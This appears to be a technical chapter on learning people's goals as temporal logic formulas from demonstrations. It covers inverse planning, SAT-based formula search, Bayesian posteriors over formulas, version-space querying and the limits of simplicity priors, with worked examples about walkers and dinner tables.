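A teacher may take a detour to show the learner something, but an efficient agent takes one only if something is in the way. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use this to learn from successful demonstrations alone, since asking a person to demonstrate failures, such as spilling a drink or crashing a robot, can be unsafe. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a quantity such as distance or effort while satisfying an unknown formula. Suppose the shortest way to C runs through B and the demonstrator goes around it. "Reach C and keep out of B" explains this path, but "reach C" alone does not, because someone with only that goal would have gone straight through B.

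The method tests candidate explanations with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem under mild assumptions. For one constraint $g(x) \leq 0$ and cost $c(x)$, they include

$$\nabla c(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda \geq 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x) = 0$$

The first equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would violate the constraint. The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint keeps the cost from falling. The last equation means that $\lambda$ can be nonzero only where the path touches the constraint's boundary.

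Modelling how the agent plans also helps infer thresholds, which the labelling function otherwise fixes in advance. Suppose a walker has to come within some unknown distance of A before going to C, and she turns away three metres from A. If five metres had been close enough, she would have turned earlier, so the threshold must be three metres. If she instead passes three metres from A on a straight line to C, she has made no detour, so any threshold of three metres or more would fit.

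Real demonstrators are rarely exactly optimal, so Chou and colleagues also allow the optimality conditions to fail slightly and look for the explanation under which they fail least. Learning the shape of a region requires only that the path be nearly optimal given the demonstrator's overall plan, but learning the logical structure also requires the plan itself, such as the order of the stops, to be reasonably good. If the observer is unsure of the cost, the method can estimate it along with the formula. This adds an ambiguity, since a walker might go around B because it is forbidden or because it is muddy and she dislikes mud.

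Under mild assumptions, Chou and colleagues' method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, so it may omit a real rule that never forced a detour. The chance-corrected likelihood instead favours the strictest formula and may add a rule that nobody intended. Chou and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks for a seven-joint robot arm and a four-rotor drone, and report better results than earlier methods that also learn from successful demonstrations alone.

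### Training a rival to reveal the rules

*ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tries to learn the rule that demonstrators obeyed while pursuing a known reward. It trains an agent on that reward to find out what the demonstrators could have done. If the agent gets more reward than the demonstrators by doing something they never did, they were probably obeying a rule against it.

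The method alternates between two steps. A genetic search looks for a formula that is true of every demonstration and of as few of the earlier agents' traces as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that formula, and the next search uses this agent's traces too. After four or five searches, the method keeps the formula whose agent acts most like the demonstrators. The formulas can combine temporal operators freely and include thresholds that the method learns. It penalizes large formulas instead of using a prior.

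For each of the four simulated tasks, the table gives the share of runs in new environments that broke the true rule, using one learned formula per task. It includes only runs in which the agent obeyed the learned formula, so the violations come from errors in the formula.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Keep away from red, and from blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
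| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two marks and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 100 | 11.2% |

For the first task, the learned formula keeps the agent 0.205 units from red, where the true threshold is 0.2. Its structure is slightly different but has the same meaning unless the agent starts in a green area. The formula for the second task has a loophole. In the notation used here, it is

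$$((\mathbf{F}\,blue)\;\mathbf{U}\;green)\;\mathbf{U}\;red$$

This accepts a trace that visits green, red and blue at three successive steps, which is the wrong order. The demonstrations gave no reason to exclude such a trace, and similar loopholes may explain some of the 18.5%.

When Cho and colleagues counted all runs, the results were worse. The highest violation rate in the training environments was 32.5%, for the first navigation task. In new environments, the rate for inserting a peg rose to 63.3%. They attribute this partly to a strict measure, which counts a whole run as a violation if it goes wrong at any moment, and partly to the training method, which lets agents trade small violations for reward. The violations were very small on average. Still, an observer who judged the formula by the agent's behaviour would have blamed the formula for mistakes that mostly came from the agent.

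The five competing methods, none of which learns temporal formulas, did much worse. In new environments they broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except on the wiping task, where one method often got stuck at the start. All the methods received the measurements that appear in the true rules, so the comparison does not show how well any of them would perform when given many irrelevant measurements.

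The peg rule also transferred to a real robot arm. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, but the arm inserted pegs into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. For each experiment, the researchers trained the agent for four hours on the real robot.

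## Searching a space of millions of formulas

The likelihoods described so far score a formula once somebody has proposed it. The observer still has to find the formulas worth scoring.

### How fast formulas multiply

A formula is a tree. Its leaves are propositions or negated propositions, and every other node is an operator with one or two branches below it. Take two propositions, which give four kinds of leaf, three one-place operators ("next", "eventually" and "always") and four two-place operators ("and", "or", "if" and "until"). The size of a formula is its number of nodes, with a negated proposition counting as one. A tree with $n$ nodes has either a one-place operator above a tree with $n-1$ nodes, or a two-place operator above two trees that share $n-1$ nodes between them. The number of trees is therefore

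$$t(1) = 4, \qquad t(n) = 3\,t(n-1) + 4\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} t(i)\,t(n-1-i)$$

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 12 | 100 | 684 | 5,828 | 48,972 | 439,076 |

By size 7, each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by about nine, and this factor slowly approaches 11 as the formulas grow. With ten propositions instead of two, it approaches 21.

Many of these trees are equivalent. On finite traces, the 100 trees of size 3 express only 34 goals that no smaller tree expresses. Some of the others swap the two arguments of "and", or write "not $p$ or $q$" as "if $p$ then $q$". Four of them have the form $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{X}\,p$, which no finite trace can satisfy because the last step has no next step. Such duplicates distort a prior over expressions and slow the search.

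### Building formulas from the bottom up

The most direct method generates formulas in order of size. It starts with the leaves and records whether each one holds at each step of each trace. To build a larger formula, it applies an operator to smaller ones and computes the new formula's record from theirs, as in the table of three formulas evaluated on two dinners. A formula is consistent with the examples if it is true of every acceptable trace and false of every unacceptable one.

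Those two dinners show what comes out. Someone puts down the plate and then the bowl in trace 1, which the host accepts. In trace 2, which the host rejects, someone puts down the bowl, touches the centrepiece and then puts down the plate. With the three propositions *plate*, *bowl* and *touch*, there are 6 trees of size 1, 18 of size 2 and 198 of size 3. No formula of size 1 is consistent, because both traces start with an empty table. Three formulas of size 2 are:

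- $\mathbf{X}\,plate$ (the plate is down at the second step)
- $\mathbf{X}\,\neg bowl$ (no bowl at the second step)
- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$ (nobody ever touches the centrepiece)

Ten formulas of size 3 are also consistent, including "no bowl until the plate is down". The method builds that formula from the leaves $\neg bowl$ and $plate$, neither of which is consistent by itself, so it also has to store formulas that are not consistent.

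Roy and Huang shrink the search space by discarding forms that always have a shorter equivalent. For example, $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means the same as $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$, and $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi \land \mathbf{G}\,\psi$ means the same as $\mathbf{G}(\varphi \land \psi)$. They also discard formulas that join an expression to itself. Rules like these take little computation but miss some duplicates, such as $\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg bowl$ and $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{X}\,\neg bowl$.

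A search can prune far more formulas by keeping only one for each record. The two dinners have eight steps in total, so there are at most $2^8 = 256$ different records, and the search never needs to store more formulas than that. Replacing part of a formula with something that has the same record can't change the result on these traces, but it can change the result on other traces. This pruning therefore finds one formula that fits and discards others that fit equally well.

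### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

A satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. Programs called SAT solvers are very good at answering this, even with millions of variables. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, use one to search for formulas:

1. Choose a size $n$ and number the nodes of an unknown formula from 1 to $n$, so that every node has a higher number than the nodes below it. Node $n$ is the top.
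2. Introduce a variable for each possible label of each node, and for each possible link from a node to a lower one. Require every node to have exactly one label.
3. Introduce a variable $y_{i,t}$ for each node $i$ and each step $t$ of each trace, which is true if the part of the formula below node $i$ holds at that step. Add conditions that enforce the meaning of the operators. For example, if node 5 is "not" and leads to node 3, then $y_{5,t}$ must be the opposite of $y_{3,t}$ at every step.
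4. Require $y_{n,0}$ to be true for every acceptable trace and false for every unacceptable one.
5. Run the solver. If no assignment works, add one to $n$ and start again.

The first assignment that works gives a smallest consistent formula, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The search always ends if no trace has both labels, because a long enough formula can specify where each acceptable trace differs from each unacceptable one.

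For the two dinners, the problem has 40 variables at size 2 and 175 at size 7. The solver therefore doesn't have to list the formulas one by one, and it can rule out many at once when it finds that a combination of labels leads to a contradiction.

Neider and Gavran count "not" as a separate node, so $\mathbf{X}\,\neg bowl$ and $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$ have size 3 in their system. This makes $\mathbf{X}\,plate$ the only smallest consistent formula, whereas it tied with the other two under the earlier measure. The answer here depends on how we count symbols, but the host probably doesn't care about that and just wants the plate down before the bowl.

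In tests on 192 sets of about 5 to 500 labelled traces, the method frequently ran out of time on sets of more than about 200. A variant for larger sets runs the solver on small subsets and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree, which classifies a trace by checking whether it satisfies one formula after another. With the best settings, this variant took 21 seconds on average and never ran out of time. On average, its formulas were 1.41 times as large as the original method's, though about 70% were the same size.

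Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, encode an alternating automaton instead of tracking each part of the formula directly. Such an automaton can split into branches while reading a trace, requiring either all of them or at least one to succeed. This branching keeps the automaton as small as the formula, whereas an ordinary deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

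One of their experiments shows that a formula can classify behaviours accurately without describing the goal. In a planning problem about shipping five orders, they created four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping sequence, and learned a formula to tell one behaviour from the others. Learning took about a tenth of a second, and a few examples of each behaviour were enough to classify new ones accurately. But most of the formulas had only three nodes and did not describe the sequence. One with a perfect score required that order 5 not ship until a certain number of stacks was available, which happened to separate the four behaviours in this environment. A robot that adopted this formula as its goal could ship the other four orders in any sequence.

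### Why the smallest formula is hard to find

Finding some consistent formula is easy, since one can always spell out the differences between the traces, but finding a small one is hard. Pommellet, Stan and Scatton note that learning LTL formulas is NP-complete even for simple fragments on finite traces, which is why recent methods tend to use SAT solvers. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

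*The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) is an early study of this question. The problem is already hard for formulas that use only "next" and "and" with a single proposition. If the proposition is "the candle is lit", such a formula can only list steps at which the candle must be lit. Suppose the candle stays lit throughout one acceptable dinner but is out at various steps of many unacceptable ones. The formula must then list, for each unacceptable dinner, at least one step when the candle is out. Choosing the fewest steps that do this is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. If the candle is out only at the last step of one unacceptable dinner, every consistent formula must include that step. All consistent formulas then need the same number of "next" operators, so the shortest is the one that lists the fewest steps.

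Two-place operators make the search difficult. Without them, every satisfiable formula over finite traces reduces to a leaf $p$, $\mathbf{F}\,p$, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ or $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,p$ with some number of "next" operators in front. An observer could try all of these formulas quickly, but these formulas can't express an order between two events or a choice between two places.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and in practice the methods find goals with five or six symbols in seconds. But the computation required grows steeply for long goals, and NP-hardness makes it unlikely that a better algorithm will remove that growth.

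### Smallest formulas and MAP formulas

These methods don't use probability, but they give nearly the same answer as a simple Bayesian model. Suppose each extra node divides the prior by the same number, and the likelihood is one for a formula that fits every example and zero for any other. The MAP formula is then always a smallest consistent formula. Neider and Gavran justify the search for small formulas on the grounds that people understand them more easily. That is a good reason to prefer small formulas in a report about a faulty system, but a weaker reason to believe that they are what somebody wants.

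The observer loses the rest of the posterior. Neider and Gavran point out that several formulas with different meanings can tie for smallest. Their method returns whichever one the solver finds first, although a user can ask for more.

The two dinners show how much an observer can miss by keeping only one formula. Suppose each node divides the prior by 20, a negated proposition counts as one node, and we consider only formulas of up to three nodes. The three consistent formulas of size 2 then each have a posterior probability of 29%, and "no bowl until the plate is down" has 1.4%. At the next dinner, the plate arrives one step later than in trace 1, still before the bowl, and nobody touches the centrepiece. An observer who kept only $\mathbf{X}\,plate$ would reject this dinner. An observer who averaged over all 13 consistent formulas would give it a 70% chance of being acceptable.

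Requiring a formula to fit every trace also makes the search vulnerable to labelling errors. One mislabelled trace excludes the true formula, and the search then looks for a larger formula that fits the mistake. A likelihood that allows for errors would lower the true formula's probability without eliminating it.

### When every example is acceptable

Demonstrations usually include no failures, which makes the smallest consistent formula useless. If the language has a symbol for "true", that formula fits any set of acceptable examples because it accepts every trace, and no formula is shorter. Without that symbol, the search still finds something trivial. From trace 1 alone, it might return "there is no plate at the first step".

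The observer needs a reason to prefer formulas that accept fewer traces. The size principle provides one through the likelihood, as does a comparison with chance. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) build the preference into the search in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. They set a maximum formula size and look for a formula that fits all the examples, with the condition that no other formula within that size fits them while accepting strictly fewer traces. One of their two approaches generates its own negative examples to rule out formulas that are too permissive.

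This doesn't always produce a single goal. With a limit of three nodes, trace 1 is compatible with both "nobody ever touches the centrepiece" and "the plate is down at every step from the second on". Both remain because neither implies the other and no stricter formula within the limit fits the trace.

The size limit now acts as a prior. If it is too low, the formula leaves out real requirements, but if it is high enough, the strictest formula accepts exactly the demonstrated traces, which is the same overfitting that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found with their comparison to chance. Choosing the limit means deciding how much evidence should justify an extra symbol, which the demonstrations alone don't determine.

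### Random walks through the grammar

Markov chain Monte Carlo aims at the whole posterior. It takes a random walk through the formulas, arranged so that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. For a grammar, a convenient step is to cut off part of the tree and grow it again:

1. Choose one node of the current formula $\varphi$, with equal probability for each.
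2. Delete everything from that node down, and let the grammar generate a random replacement. This gives a new formula $\varphi'$.
3. Move to $\varphi'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at $\varphi$.

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \varphi')}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \varphi)} \times \frac{|\varphi|}{|\varphi'|}\right)$$

Here $|\varphi|$ is the number of nodes at which the walk can cut the formula. The prior doesn't appear because the grammar already proposes probable branches more often. If the rule probabilities are averaged over instead of fixed, the priors no longer cancel and must be included. The ratio of sizes corrects for any particular node being less likely to be chosen in a larger tree.

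Suppose each label on the two dinners has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the walk is at "eventually the plate is down". This formula has two nodes and accepts both dinners, so it gets one label wrong and has a likelihood of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The walk proposes "no bowl until the plate is down", which has three nodes and a likelihood of 0.81. The ratio is $9 \times 2/3 = 6$, so the walk is certain to accept the move. It would accept the reverse move with probability 1/6. These occasional steps to a worse formula let the walk escape from a formula that fits well but can't be improved by changing one branch.

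The proportion of time the walk spends at each formula estimates that formula's posterior probability, and adding up the proportions for equivalent formulas estimates the probability of the goal they express. But it is hard to tell when the walk has gone on long enough. If a goal needs two clauses and neither improves the fit without the other, the walk has to find both in one lucky regrowth or pass through formulas with lower probability. Even a walk confined to one template can fail to reach the right formula, as may have happened with Shah and colleagues' sampler.

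Proposing better candidate goals helps the search. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, use statistics about which subgoals occur together to propose words that complete the letters already stacked, and then weigh those words by inverse planning.

### Searching where the demonstration is surprising

Vazquez-Chanlatte's *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* uses the demonstration to decide what to change, whereas regrowing a random branch doesn't account for what was wrong with the old formula. It combines a maximum-entropy planner, which predicts what someone with a given goal would do, with a learner that infers an automaton from labelled examples.

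Suppose the current candidate is "reach C", the shortest way to C runs through B, and the walker goes around B. The planner predicts that someone with this goal will walk straight on, so the start of the detour is surprising. The search picks such a surprising point and selects a path that the planner predicted instead. This path goes through B and is acceptable under the candidate goal, so the search provisionally labels it unacceptable. The learner then looks for a small automaton that accepts the demonstration and rejects the labelled path, such as one for "reach C and keep out of B". The planner checks whether the demonstration is now less surprising, and the process repeats.

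In this way a single acceptable demonstration produces the negative examples that a learner needs. The planner is slow, but the search runs it only on candidates that already account for the conjectures. The conjectures can be wrong, so the search must be able to withdraw them. The method also depends on the planner roughly matching how people behave. If the walker simply likes a longer walk, every step of her detour is surprising, and the search will keep adding false prohibitions to explain it.

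### Traces with errors in them

A demonstration can also have a correct label but errors in its recorded trace, so Fahim and colleagues group each recorded trace with similar ones. Trace 1 has 12 entries, one for each of three propositions at each of four steps. Its group contains 13 traces if at most one entry is wrong and 79 if at most two are. The groups are smaller if the user knows which sensor failed and when.

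The SAT encoding adds a variable for each possible trace, which is true if the search uses that trace. If the search uses a trace, the whole formula must give the right result on it. Each group in which the search uses no trace adds a penalty of one divided by the number of recorded traces. The solver looks for the smallest formula whose total penalty stays below a threshold. This is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem, in which the variables are true or false but the solver minimises a numerical cost.

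Fahim and colleagues tested this on ten cases with a known formula and call the results preliminary. The method never returned the true formula, though they argue that its answers were closer than an earlier method's. Four of the cases concern an air conditioner that should come on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of them, the method learned that whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the heat.

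The comparison also mixes two improvements, the treatment of errors and a hint from the user. Fahim and colleagues let the user name propositions that the formula must mention, which restricts the hypothesis space. The earlier method did much better once they added the same option to it. In one of the air-conditioner cases, it then found exactly the same formula as the new method, in 0.9 seconds instead of 27. So some of the new method's advantage comes from the hint rather than the treatment of errors.

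The wrong answers are mostly too short. For example, when the truth was "eventually $x_0$", all the methods returned just $x_0$. This happens because the methods prefer the smallest formula and allow some misfit. Each entry the search may change, and each group it may ignore, makes it easier for a short formula to pass. A Bayesian observer would penalize each correction according to how often sensors fail, so a formula that assumes fewer errors could score higher than a shorter one.

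### Asking about millions of candidates

With enough memory, an observer can keep every consistent formula up to some size. This set, called the version space, contains the goals that still have positive probability under a yes-or-no likelihood. Weighting them by their priors therefore gives the full posterior, whereas a search for one smallest formula returns only a single goal.

Roy and Huang use a version space to decide what to ask a teacher. Their learner keeps one formula as its current hypothesis and looks for a trace on which that formula and a rival disagree, by tracking what each still requires after every step. If none exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, which eliminates at least one of the two formulas and often many others.

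A test of this method used 36 target formulas and a simulated teacher. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any trace. For the other 16, it could ask only about traces that were possible in a simulated environment, such as a small office or a taxi world. Each target had five runs, and the learner found an equivalent formula in all 180. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for the 20 unrestricted targets and 2.5 more for the 16 restricted ones. Its largest search generated 5.1 million formulas, compared with 17.7 million possible trees of up to eight nodes over three propositions.

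Targets of size 7 took 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten. These searches generated an average of 3.9 million formulas. Singling out one of them would take about 22 yes-or-no answers, even if each answer halved the number remaining. The learner can need slightly fewer labels because it doesn't have to distinguish equivalent formulas.

For targets of size 7, enumeration took 8.8 seconds and a SAT-based version of the learner took 22.4. The SAT solver finds a first formula quickly but is slow to list them all, because it can number the nodes of the same formula in many ways and each numbering counts as a new solution. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from eight to nine, only 2 of 8 solver runs finished within ten minutes, although all eight had already found the right formula. Enumeration still finished in about 70 seconds, but it used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, compared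 with 0.6 for the solver. Raising the limit by another one or two symbols would therefore exhaust an ordinary computer's memory.

The learner could stop before it found the right formula. When it compared its hypothesis with only the three most similar rivals in each round, it succeeded in 64 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces. The closest rivals were often the same formula written differently, so no question could tell them apart and the learner stopped. Random tests of the final answer caught all the failures with unrestricted traces, but in the environments, 300 random runs exposed only 21 of 135 wrong answers. Those wrong formulas differed from the target only in situations that random behaviour rarely produces.

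The teacher could also hint at the kind of requirement involved, such as that something was missing or out of order. When the learner used a correct hint to restrict the search, it needed 10% fewer labels with unrestricted traces and 16% fewer in the environments. Restricting the search with wrong hints reduced successes from 100 to 74 out of 100 with unrestricted traces, and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in the environments. When the learner used a wrong hint only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, it still found every target. Using a wrong hint this way is like starting with a mistaken prior that evidence can overcome, while restricting the search with it gives the true goal a prior of zero.

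These results are the best evidence so far that searching millions of formulas is feasible, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and a single wrong label would have permanently removed the target from the version space. The learner was also given the target's size to within one node. And it could query any trace, whereas someone who only watches an agent sees only the behaviour the agent happens to show.

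## When several goals fit the same demonstrations

Roy and Huang's learner could separate two rival formulas by asking a teacher about a trace on which they disagreed. An observer who only watches can't ask, so several goals often fit everything she has seen, and she must choose among them using the prior and the likelihood. In the map grammar, "C" has a prior probability of 0.233 and "A then C" has 0.0054, a ratio of 43 to 1.

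### The same walk, again and again

Suppose someone walks to A, then to C, and stops, on a map where visiting them in either order takes the same effort. If the likelihood depends only on whether the walk satisfies a goal, all the goals that fit keep their prior ratios, so "C" stays 43 times as probable as "A then C" however many such walks we see. The expressions that the walk satisfies have 59% of the grammar's prior probability. Dividing their priors by this total gives posteriors of 39% each for "A" and "C" and 0.9% for "A then C". In Shah and colleagues' simulated navigation task, the posterior under a yes-or-no likelihood also favoured formulas with high priors, which tended to be simple and uninformative.

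A planning likelihood also depends on what else the walker could have done. The next table uses the invented likelihoods from the first worked example: 0.02 for "C", 0.4 for "A and C" and 0.8 for "A then C". The prior for "A and C" combines the priors of its two shortest expressions. The posteriors in the table illustrate the calculation for three candidate goals and are not a published result.

| Walks seen | C | A and C | A then C |
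|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 2% | 33% | 65% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

Two walks are enough to make "C" unlikely, even though it starts far ahead. Separating the other two goals takes longer. "A then C" and "A and C" are tied after one walk, and each further walk doubles the odds in favor of "A then C", which leads by $2^{n-1}$ to 1 after $n$ walks. If the observer scores each way of writing "A and C" separately, "A then C" leads each of them by 2 to 1 after one walk.

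Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' participants already favoured "A then C" after one walk, which fits the calculation without pooling. This is weak evidence about how people count goals, because the questionnaire listed each desire only once, in plain English.

### How quickly evidence overtakes a prior

For any two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ and demonstrations $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ that are independent given the goal, Bayes' rule gives

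$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)}{P(g_2 \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid g_1)}{P(d_i \mid g_2)}$$

The prior enters the calculation once, but every demonstration multiplies the odds again. If each walk doubles the odds for "A then C" over "A and C", 20 walks cancel even a prior that favours "A and C" by a million to one. An observer who wrongly believes that order matters usually learns the truth faster, because the first walk from C to A nearly eliminates "A then C". If the walker doesn't care about order, that walk comes on the second day on average.

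How much a walk reveals about whether order matters depends on the map. In the earlier example, where A lies on the way to C and visiting it first saves four units of cost, someone indifferent to order would go to A first 98% of the time, so canceling the 2-to-1 prior advantage of "A and C" takes about 38 identical walks instead of one.

The formula also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, which is doubtful when one person provides many of them. Suppose one in five people who don't care about order pick one at random and then stick to it forever. For $n$ walks from A to C by the same person, the likelihood of "A and C" relative to "A then C" is

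$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2^n}$$

This never falls below 0.1, so with pooled priors the odds for "A then C" never exceed 5 to 1, however many walks the observer sees. If ten different people each took the walk once, the odds would rise to 512 to 1. The unnecessary rule about the fork and the spoon may have come from habits like this.

### Rules that nobody puts to the test

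Sometimes more demonstrations don't help distinguish two goals. Suppose B lies at the end of a side street, away from every sensible route to C. Someone who only wants to reach C will take exactly the same walks as someone who also wants to avoid B. Every likelihood ratio in the product is then 1, so the two goals keep their prior ratio however many walks we observe.

The prior alone therefore decides whether the observer believes in the prohibition. If an extra clause divides her prior by 43, as an extra connective does in the map grammar, she will still think the prohibition probably doesn't exist. Another observer, who includes each candidate clause with probability 0.8, as Shah and colleagues do, will still favor the prohibition by 4 to 1. Watching the walker for longer would not bring the two observers closer to agreement.

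The disagreement has no practical consequences until the map changes. If roadworks make the route through B the shortest and the walker still goes around it, that single detour may be nearly enough to show that the walker is avoiding B. If the detour has a probability of 0.02 for someone who doesn't mind B and 0.8 for someone who avoids it, seeing it multiplies the odds of avoidance by 40.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers numerical rewards from behaviour, have studied this problem for longer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a result showing that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. In principle, an observer could reduce it much further by watching an optimal agent under every possible set of rules for how actions lead to results. In practice, people are unlikely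 to keep rearranging their surroundings so that a robot can learn what they would never do.

Rewards have an extra ambiguity that yes-or-no formulas avoid. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour in a known environment determines a reward only up to a function $\Phi$ that depends on the state. One can add

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every action without changing the behaviour, where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one and $\beta$ the discount factor. Each step collects the value of the state it enters and pays back the value of the state it leaves. Reward machines inherit this ambiguity. For example, a machine for "A, then C" could pay 1 at C, or 0.4 at A and 0.6 at C. A walker who always completes both visits and doesn't discount the future would behave the same way under either.

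### Goals outside the language

A goal that the language can't express has a prior of zero, and the observer divides its share of the probability among the goals she can express. Suppose B lies on the straight road to C, and the walker goes round by way of A to keep out of B. The map grammar has no "not", so it can't express this goal. If the candidates are again "C", "A and C" and "A then C", the observer gets the table above, and after five walks she is 94% sure that the walker wants to visit A and then C. More walks make her more confident. If B then disappears from the map, the observer will wrongly expect the walker to keep visiting A.

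Posterior probabilities don't show whether any candidate fits the demonstrations well, because they add up to 100% even when every candidate fits badly. Suppose the only candidates in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's grid test had been "avoid lava", "dry off before recharging" and the two together, with equal priors. The combined rule would have had a posterior probability of 99.97%, even though random action explains the demonstrations better than any of the three.

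As a precaution, the observer can add a candidate called "something else", which predicts random behaviour. If it had the same prior as each of the others, its posterior probability would be 88% in this example. But it wouldn't help with the walker who avoids B, because "A then C" predicts her walks very well. The observer can discover that mistake only by thinking of the right kind of goal or by watching the walker on a different map.

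### Who supplies the propositions

The vocabulary excludes goals in the same way, and in most of these methods a person has to supply it. If they leave out a proposition for "the candle is lit", the observer gives zero probability to every goal about candles and doesn't detect the omission.

Random and systematic labelling errors affect the inference differently. If a sensor misses one visit to A in ten at random, a likelihood that allows for errors is enough, since most of the traces are still correct. It is not enough for systematic errors. If the labelling function counts anyone within five metres of A as having visited it, and the only road to C passes four metres from A, every walk to C will be recorded as including a visit to A. An observer who only checks formulas against traces may treat these walks as ever stronger evidence that the walker cares about A. If she models planning with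 the same labels, she will keep her prior, because nobody could reach C without triggering the label.

Learning the propositions too, as some methods for signal temporal logic do, would reduce this dependence on the designer. Texada, a tool for software logs, instead treats every distinct log entry as a new proposition. This needs no designer, but Shah and colleagues point out that a system with $n$ true-or-false properties could then have $2^n$ propositions. Eight pieces of tableware would give 256, one for each arrangement, and a formula about "arrangement 117" is hard to interpret.

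Learned propositions can also hide the complexity of a goal. If the observer can draw any region on the map, she can draw one that covers exactly where the walker has been and conclude that the goal is "always stay in this region". The formula has only two symbols and fits perfectly, because the details of the path are in the shape of the region. A prior that favours short formulas doesn't penalise this unless it also counts the length of the propositions' definitions.

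### Can simplicity separate a goal from bad planning?

So far the observer has assumed that the walker plans fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if she also has to infer how the walker plans. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

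Without further assumptions, every reward $R$ fits the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, because one can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. More observations don't help, since even an observer who knows the complete policy can't rule out any reward.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some absurd pairs are very simple. For our walker, they would include:

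- a planner that always takes this walk whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each step of this walk and 0 for any other step;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward multiplied by −1.

Any program that produces a correct planner-reward pair can be extended to produce an absurd pair. The extended program runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, then turns the policy into an absurd pair. In a reasonable programming language, this extra step takes only a few instructions, so the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation.

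Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than this minimum, though they support this with arguments and a conjecture, not a proof. A reasonable pair has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wishes from mistakes.

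These arguments are weaker than the first step. A reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. It contains information that the behaviour lacks, such as which actions were mistakes, but this doesn't make it longer than the alternatives. A program that prints a million digits of pi contains information that the digits lack, such as which formula it uses, yet it is far shorter than the digits. The arguments would also seem to prevent physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, since one can always call the whole history of the universe an initial condition.

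The argument about negation is harder to answer. A walker who wants C and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates C and plans as badly as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a constant length to the explanation. If it adds five bits, the simplicity prior favours the sensible explanation by 32 to 1, but that ratio comes entirely from the choice of programming language. The rule about B could be tested on another map, but these two explanations predict the same behaviour on every map, so no evidence can change the ratio. An assistant that chose the wrong one would steer the walker away from what she wants.

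Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. Grammar-based methods already make such assumptions. Inverse planning assumes that the agent is roughly efficient, and even the chance-corrected likelihood assumes that she does no worse than chance. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out these methods, but it shows that the grammar's preference for short goals can't replace such assumptions.

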